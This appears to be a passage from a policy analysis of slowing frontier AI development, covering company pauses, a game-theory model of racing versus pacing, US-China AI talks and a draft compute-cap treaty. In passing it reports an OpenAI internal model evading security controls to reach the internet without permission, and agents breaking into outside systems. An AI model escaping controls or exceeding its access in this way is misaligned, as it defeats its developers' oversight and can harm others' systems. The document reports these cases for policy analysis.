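A waiting period has more effect if models start to build their successors quickly. If each model must wait w days before helping to build the next, there can be at most 365/w generations in a year. That is 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90. Anthropic's rule would stop models from replacing themselves every few hours, but it would still allow 26 generations in a year, which could be dangerously fast. The longer wait in Amodei's proposed law would meaningfully limit the pace.

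A company could try to evade the rule by making a series of models, none "significantly" more capable than the one before. To prevent this, the agency could compare each new model with the last one that had completed its wait, so that small improvements would add up.

### What developers have done and what they ask of others

| | Own actions | What it wants from others |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 14-day wait; next model's training delayed by at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models paused | A law with a longer wait and limits tied to safety |
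| **OpenAI** | Training of its most powerful models delayed in September; scores on one measure of capability published | A common limit that no developer crosses until oversight improves |

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, for its next model. It had planned to start in November but will now wait until January at the earliest and may extend the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. More than 100 technical staff are also moving to safety and security work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Dozens had already moved. Anthropic is also pausing new releases until it gets better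 at detecting misuse.

These steps slowed Anthropic down, so they are deeper than most of the pledges in the last section, but it is unclear how much of this the company would have done anyway. It used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which any company might want to do. Its shares rose on the day of the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors do not seem to have expected a heavy loss. Anthropic also describes its measures as experiments, which it can end at any time.

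*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its training in September after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Sam Altman has also taken OpenAI's staff through three proposals discussed in the industry. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

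Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed Amodei's September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Backing the essay did not commit anyone to slowing down. The day before the second essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a big improvement in its Gemini models.

By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed down separately for a while. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still argued that a company slowing down alone risks handing control of the technology to one that does not, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026).

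### A model of two firms

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

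There is no danger while neither firm's capability is ahead of safety. Once the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters occur. A hazard of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster in a year.

A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at the rate

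profit = e^(αA − βB), with α larger than β.

Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at the rate α − β. If both advance only as fast as safety does, it grows at g(α − β). The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β.

Suppose both firms start exactly level with safety, each with a profit of 1 a year, and that λ is the same however far they move ahead. If they pace for ever, disaster never happens, and each firm's future profits are worth

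pacing = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race for ever, profits grow faster but may end at any time. The chance that a firm is still earning after t years is e^(−λt), so the hazard works like an addition to the discount rate:

racing = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth more when r − g(α − β) is smaller than r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up when both slow from 1 to g. Pacing together is therefore better for the firms when the hazard is larger than this loss.

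With r = 0.25, α − β = 0.2 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 6.7. Racing is worth 10 if λ is 0.05 and 4 if λ is 0.2, and the two are equal when λ is 0.1. On these numbers, both firms prefer to race even when the chance of disaster is 5 per cent a year, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

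### When pacing is an equilibrium

The comparison so far shows which outcome the firms would choose if they could decide together. But each firm decides alone, so pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same.

If λ is below 0.1 in this example, pacing cannot last. Either firm can start racing and be sure of at least 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), whatever its rival does, because it faces the same danger as if both were racing and earns more if the rival is slow.

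If λ is above 0.1, pacing can be an equilibrium, but racing may be one too. A leader that slows from 1 to g while its rival keeps racing loses growth of (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress still reduces the leader's profit. Slowing down alone benefits the leader only if λ is larger than (1 − g)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, this second threshold is 0.15.

| Hazard λ | Is racing together an equilibrium? | Is pacing together an equilibrium? |
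|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Yes | No |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.15 | No | Yes |

Between 0.10 and 0.15, the firms are in something like the assurance game of the first section. Both prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. The loss from misplaced trust can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns only about 1.5 per cent less than if it had kept racing. A modest penalty for racing or reward for restraint might then persuade it to slow down.

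To keep pacing stable, the firms in the model need a rule for when one is ahead. The firm behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, but then stops and waits until its rival catches up or safety is achieved. This rule requires the leader to give up its lead, which few real companies would do gladly.

The firms may also start with capabilities ahead of safety. Their existing models then remain dangerous during a pause, and their profits stop growing. With the numbers above and λ at 0.2, firms level with each other would pause only if safety could catch up within about two years. If it needed longer, they would do better to keep racing and accept the danger. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before capabilities are far ahead of safety.

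### Hidden models make cheating easier

AI companies often use a model internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see what the firm has built. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival responds. The rival cannot then catch up, because both firms have the same maximum speed.

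If the hazard is between the two thresholds, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. In the example, firms could tolerate a lag of about three years if λ were 0.12, but only about eight months if λ were 0.105. Below the lower threshold, no lag is short enough, and above the upper one, pacing can last with any lag. Embedded evaluators could help by reporting a company's internal progress before it deploys anything.

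The real problem is probably worse than the modelled one. In this version, hidden models earn nothing and endanger nobody until the firm deploys them. But AI companies already use unreleased models to speed up their research, and an unreleased model can do damage, as OpenAI found when one of its own reached the internet without permission.

### How well the model fits AI

There are more than two frontier developers. In the model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so if nine companies slow down and a tenth overtakes them, their restraint does not reduce the danger. Each additional company is also another that the others must watch and that might refuse to join.

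The two firms in the model also know how large the hazard is and exactly how far safety has advanced, whereas real developers disagree about both. Suppose one company believes that λ is 0.2 and its rival believes it is 0.05. The rival expects racing to be worth 10 and pacing 6.7, so it will race no matter how much it trusts the first company. Evidence about the danger would do more to change its mind than a promise. Developers could gather some of that evidence by testing jointly, much as the nuclear powers measured the same explosions.

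The fixed rate of safety progress is another simplification, since companies can choose how much to spend on safety. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example would lower the first threshold from 0.10 to 0.02, because firms that keep level with safety would then give up much less growth. Anthropic may therefore make an agreement easier to sustain, as well as making its own models safer, by moving staff to safety work. But if researchers need capable models to study their dangers, as Amodei argues, slower progress in capabilities could slow safety research too, and pacing would help less than it does in the model.

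The model also leaves out recursive self-improvement. Its firms can never exceed a speed of 1, and neither can win outright. If a lead let a company speed up further, breaking the agreement would be more tempting, though the danger might grow faster too. The model is useful for showing what makes pacing easier or harder, but nobody knows which row of the table best describes the real companies.

### Can anyone measure the pace?

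To agree on a limit, developers need a measure of capability that they all accept. Pachocki has proposed one based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model that typically gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He wants developers to commit to a common limit and cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading a model's chain of thought. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100.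 If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they score 1.0 and 0.77 per token, and the second looks much more advanced. Developers could fix this by measuring error per character on the same unpublished text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has raised objections that are harder to answer. He argues that perplexity does not correlate well with a model's full range of capabilities and that companies can game it. They might also put more effort into post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Anthropic would rather compare several measures at once, which would make a limit harder to evade but give developers more to argue about.

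Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration shows how such arguments might go. The threshold is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already met it (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic has since said that it meets the threshold. Cotra and Anthropic disagreed by a matter of weeks, which is encouraging, but Cotra was relying on a study for which Anthropic had agreed to give METR inside access.

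The choice of measure can matter more than its precision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, while METR put the overall acceleration at a factor of just under two. Rules based on time, such as a waiting period or a later start to training, avoid some of this difficulty because an inspector can check a date much more easily than a capability. Someone still has to decide which models the rules cover.

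### Would pacing protect the leading companies?

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that the plan trusts the AI industry to regulate itself, and that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them. Other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

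Whether pacing protects the leaders depends on how it works. Suppose a leader has a capability of 100 and a follower 80, and each gains 20 a year. If both halve their speed, the follower stays 20 behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If they agree that nobody may go beyond 100, the follower catches up in a year. A common limit like Pachocki's would therefore help followers. Testing requirements could favour rich companies, although Amodei's law would exempt developers well behind the frontier.

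Karpf wrote before the second essay. The November outline addresses part of his objection because it would let the government or licensed testers stop a company from training or releasing a model. But he is right to worry about who writes the details. Anthropic would gain from a law built around practices it already follows, and legislators should expect its rivals to point this out.

### Would rivals abroad catch up?

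Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese developers do not slow down, democracies can gain at most about that much time by pacing their own development.

Suppose American companies lead China by nine months and halve their speed. After 18 months, they will have made nine months' worth of progress and China will have caught up. The frontier will have been delayed by nine months, and any further delay would put China ahead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so even a 12-month lead would allow only the low end of that range.

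He would use tighter export controls to keep China from closing the gap. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to slow China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat without an agreement, since companies that are behind learn from the leader's research. Anthropic's six-week delay is much shorter than even the lowest estimate of the US lead. A slowdown of a year or more would probably need China's cooperation.

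Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives his view some support. Above the upper threshold, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, because it avoids the danger while still ahead. But once the rival overtakes it, the danger depends on the rival's speed, so the former leader's restraint no longer makes anyone safer.

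## First steps between the United States, China and other governments

Governments have not come close to agreeing to slow AI development. By early December 2026, they had signed several declarations on AI, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. None of these texts requires a government to slow down.

| Date | Agreement | Parties | What they agreed to do | Follow-up |
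|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Identify shared risks, study them and develop their own policies | More summits and an international scientific report |
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | United States and China | Keep human control over the decision to use them | A broader understanding on military AI in 2026 |
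| September 2026 | AI dialogue and hotline | United States and China | Exchange views and set up a channel for incidents | Talks planned for November; no public rules for the hotline by the middle of that month |
| November 2026 | Understanding on military AI | United States and China | Keep people involved in major military operations | No public explanation of how it will work |

### The AI summits

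Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments at the summit signed a declaration accepting that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not require any government to change its laws or any company to change its models. Its main achievement was that the United States and China signed the same description of the danger.

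Governments committed to little more at later summits. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. China sent officials but did not sign. The Paris summit in February 2025 ended without any thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a general statement there on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China both endorsed a declaration in New Delhi a year later, but its measures were voluntary.

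On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU issued a joint statement on AI. Such statements normally create no legal duties. A binding worldwide agreement looked unlikely that autumn. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

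The summits did produce a way of classifying AI risks that rivals can use. The governments at Bletchley backed what became the International AI Safety Report, written with advice from experts nominated by about 30 countries, including China. It divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading university in Beijing, proposes organising the talks between the United States and China around the same categories. Methods like this have carried over more easily than commitments, as they did in nuclear arms control.

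### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as China-US Focus (2024) had expected. According to the Chinese account on gov.cn, China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. SecurityWeek reports that China also used the meeting to protest against American technology restrictions. The two governments never held a second round.

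In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had said much the same in 2022, and American officials had urged China to join them. The Lima statement therefore changed China's public position, but it probably didn't change either country's plans, since there is no sign that either had intended to let a computer order a nuclear strike. Neither can easily prove that it is keeping the promise, because that would mean showing the other how its command system works.

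During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials at trade negotiations in Manhattan (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the exchange as the first on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, so the new talks did not simply resume the ones in Geneva.

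Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments then published nearly identical paragraphs on AI. The White House included its paragraph in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on 25 September, and China included its own in a list of results released the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both paragraphs. The two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

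The American text uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The American text also schedules the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese text "in" November. These differences are harmless, but neither text defines what counts as an incident. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh and includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

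On 10 November, Bessent said a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover shared testing methods and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

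Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for relations in general, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent announced afterwards that they had also reached an understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described it once as requiring people to be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and once as barring AI from acting alone in "major military actions".

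The difference matters because a warship's automatic guns may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. The first version could forbid this defence, which many navies already use, while the second would probably allow it. Even "involved" is vague, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 50 targets is involved but has little control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

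The United States and China moved quickly in 2026. They agreed to talk in May, promised a hotline in September and reached a military understanding in November that covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement. But each step came at a meeting between the two presidents, who expect to meet for the fourth time that year in Miami in mid-December. Officials may have been filling the leaders' agendas rather than building on earlier work. A year with fewer summits would be a better test of whether the talks can progress on their own.

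### Safety work that rivals can share

In a 2025 paper on cooperation between rivals, Bucknall and colleagues suggest checking for four dangers before choosing a topic. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They apply these criteria to four areas of research:

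| Area | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking what a data centre was used for without seeing the model | The checking equipment could be used to spy |
| Protocols | Common steps for handling and reporting an incident | Reports could reveal too much about a model |
| Infrastructure | Ways to identify AI agents online and trace what they did | The rival could learn of or plant weaknesses in shared systems |
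| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can help make a weapon | The tests can contain dangerous knowledge and show developers how to improve a model |

Verification and protocols appear to be the more suitable areas for cooperation. A country can agree on how to report an accident without teaching its rival how to build a better model. Verification research is also more useful when both sides do it, because neither will trust a device that only the other has examined.

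Bessent's wish to share testing methods is harder to judge, because evaluations can reveal more. The two governments could separate the test procedure from the questions. The procedure includes how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and whether its filters are on. Small differences in procedure affected the results when government institutes tested the same models, so a common procedure would be useful even if each country kept its most dangerous questions secret.

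Analysts in both countries favour starting with the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua CISS calls this perhaps the most promising area for cooperation and suggests beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a similar agenda but adds unreliable AI systems. It recommends a modest exchange of technical practices without a negotiated treaty, and leaves out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

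Cooperation looks easier in biology than in cybersecurity by Bucknall and colleagues' criteria. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and neither country loses an advantage if the other's companies screen more carefully. In cybersecurity, a government that warns its rival about a software flaw may lose a way into the rival's networks. The two governments could still warn each other about attacks under way, because the attackers already know the flaws they are using.

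MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the failure in Geneva on a mismatch between political and technical officials, and recommend that each delegation include both. In a Treasury-led dialogue, the people with authority to agree may not understand what they are agreeing to, which is the opposite of the risk in a purely scientific dialogue.

### Chip controls and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. Those data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

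It could seriously slow some Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would help protect the American lead that Amodei wants to use for pacing.

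The rule could also make cooperation harder. The owner of a rented data centre can see roughly how much computing power each customer uses. If Chinese companies move their training to domestic chips inside China, foreigners will know less about it, and any later agreement will have to recover that information through inspections.

Relaxing export controls is also the most valuable concession the United States could offer. It might license more chips for a Chinese data centre that allowed inspections. Stanciuc reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the September proposal, as MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended for the talks as a whole. Leaving them out makes a hotline easier to agree on, because the dispute over chips cannot delay it, but the Americans then have little to offer in return for deeper cooperation.

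The offer may also lose value over time. Bessent says China has placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy with a licence, because it is trying to develop its own chips. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, China still has reason to want better American chips, but it will give up less for them once it has paid to build its own industry.

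The second dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building rival models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in talks in July. An American official called it the main reason that the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

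An American company that suspects a Chinese rival of copying its model will not want Chinese safety testers to query that model thousands of times or read its chain of thought. Joint tests could avoid this problem by using models that anyone can download, as the government institutes' first exercises did. The two countries could then compare testing methods, though neither would learn much about the other's most dangerous models.

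### Staying ahead, avoiding accidents or buying time

American officials mostly prioritise staying ahead of China in AI. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. In November, he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were already using. A reasonable argument for this position is that a country in the lead can spend some time on safety without falling behind, and a rival with no hope of winning may be more willing to accept limits.

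A weakness of the argument is that it has no threshold for when the lead is large enough. If only the lead matters, any safety measure that causes a month's delay is a mistake. China may also treat each new chip rule as evidence that the United States is racing, which in an assurance game makes China more likely to race too.

Others start from the danger both countries share. Xi argued for cooperation on safety at both autumn meetings, and in Washington he urged that AI remain "under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). An AI agent that escapes its developer's control could attack both Chinese and American computers, and neither government would gain from a war over an accident. But the two governments could agree that the danger is serious and still disagree about who should slow down to avoid it. China is behind, so a rule that held back only the most advanced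 developers would restrict it less than the United States.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think AI talks with China give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Even a supporter of the AI race could accept this argument for talks. Chinese officials can learn about the Americans in the same way, which is a good reason to expect both sides to be guarded.

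Sceptics suspect that talks mainly buy time. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued after the May summit that Beijing wanted to extend the trade-war truce and head off new tariffs and export controls, though it was describing relations in general rather than the AI talks. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators say that Washington sought talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls on China regardless.

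The November chip rule fits the Chinese suspicion better than the American one, because the talks did not stop the United States from acting. They might have delayed something harsher, but outsiders cannot know. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new curbs could test the limits of the thaw. The agreements on AI itself have not delayed much so far, since neither government was about to adopt a stronger one. The charge would become more serious if officials began citing the dialogue as a reason to delay domestic laws.

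### What would make the hotline more than a gesture?

An AI hotline is supposed to let leaders talk in a crisis, as the nuclear hotline of 1963 did, and also let either country warn the other about its own models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would call for a warning or what kinds of notice each side would give.

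Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese power company by mistake, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Chinese officials think at first that there is a 30 per cent chance that the American government ordered the attack. They expect that government to send a warning in 80 per cent of accidents, and to send a false one as cover in 40 per cent of deliberate attacks. A warning lowers their estimate of a deliberate attack from 30 to about 18 per cent. If the warning has to include technical records that only one deliberate attacker in ten could fake, it lowers the estimate to about 5 per cent.

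A hotline can also increase suspicion if a government fails to use it. With the original figures, the Chinese estimate rises to about 56 per cent if no warning comes, even when the only reason is that the company has not yet told the American government about the accident. The American end of the hotline will work only as well as the reporting system that Trump's AI task force is building for companies, and China will need its own reporting system.

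A useful first sign of cooperation would be a written list of incidents that each country must report, with a time limit. Governments agreed on a similar rule for nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. The convention obliges a country to report an accident if dangerous radiation may cross its borders, and to say when and where it happened. An AI version could include any agent that breaks into systems in the other country without its developer's permission. Early reports would be even more valuable for AI, because other countries can eventually detect radiation from an unreported nuclear accident, but an AI accident may leave no clear sign of where it began.

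The two countries could also each name technical staff who are on duty at all hours and have them practise together on an invented incident twice a year. This would cost almost nothing and would quickly show whether "SI incident" and "AI incident" mean the same thing to the people answering the messages.

As with the concessions in Osgood's GRIT, a warning would be stronger evidence of good faith if the sender risked or gave up something by sending it. The United States would give away little by telling China about an accident the Chinese had already discovered, but it would risk blame and lose some secrecy by reporting one they had not noticed.

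Finally, the hotline has to keep working during disputes, which earlier channels between the two countries have often failed to do. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Yet when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. China called off the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

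China has tended to treat contact as a favour it can withdraw to show displeasure, while American officials value contact most when relations are bad. A good test of the AI hotline would be whether China kept answering it after the next chip rule or dispute over Taiwan. The two governments could make that more likely by having technical staff run the hotline, with standing permission to exchange warnings without a minister's approval.

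## An agreement to limit computing power

Under a compute agreement, governments would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train AI models and check that everyone complied. This is a far deeper commitment than a hotline, and the detailed proposals have come from researchers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a much fuller draft with fifteen articles, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to halt the development of superintelligence until it can go ahead safely, which they think could take decades.

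### Why limit chips?

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Tests of finished models are also an unreliable basis for a treaty. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often off target. Compute is a cruder measure, but a developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts.

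Very few companies can make the chips that supply this compute. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear technology. Nuclear exporters control civilian products that could be used in weapons, and each of these products has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore count most new chips. They would also need access to China's own chip industry, which is smaller but growing.

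Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. An H100, the Nvidia chip that these proposals use as a unit, draws 700 watts. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can spot its power lines and waste heat. By contrast, 16 H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

### What the draft agreement would require

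The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

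These limits are very low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and Belfield puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵. Nobody could legally train another model on the scale of GPT-4, though companies could keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and because training methods keep improving. The agreement could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

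To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each government would register every cluster with more computing power or memory (1,280 gigabytes) than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction.

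Companies could still own their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, for example by monitoring their power use or repeating some of the declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow companies to run finished models. If inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

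The draft also restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, faster AI chips and ways to spread training over many small sites. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. If a member suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block one on its own territory. Complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention have a similar weakness. The draft partly compensates by protecting satellite surveillance and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

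Members could respond to a violation with sanctions, then with cyberattacks on the offender's AI projects, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. They would promise in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. This threat is credible against a small country, but the United States and China probably would not accept a strike on their own soil, even after making that promise.

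A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The ABM and INF treaties required only six months' notice. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal is hard to prevent, but mention that the two countries could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters.

Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from members or sell AI services to them. Countries that joined could use the members' computing clusters, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. In an article on non-members, MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries refused to join, because those countries could not replace their chips as they wore out or became obsolete. That is plausible for most countries, but China can make its own chips, so the plan depends on China joining.

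### How quickly could someone break the limit?

The time a training run takes is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip).

An H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the usual precision. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so suppose that only 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second are useful. A run of 10²⁴ operations would then take 1,000 chips about 29 days and 16 chips about five years. Scher and colleagues assume that someone cheating would use less precise numbers, which the chips process faster, and that the chips would spend less time waiting. That gives about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 chips would take only two years.

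| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ at 4 × 10¹⁴ per chip | Time at about 10¹⁵ per chip | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | Probably hard |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Hard |

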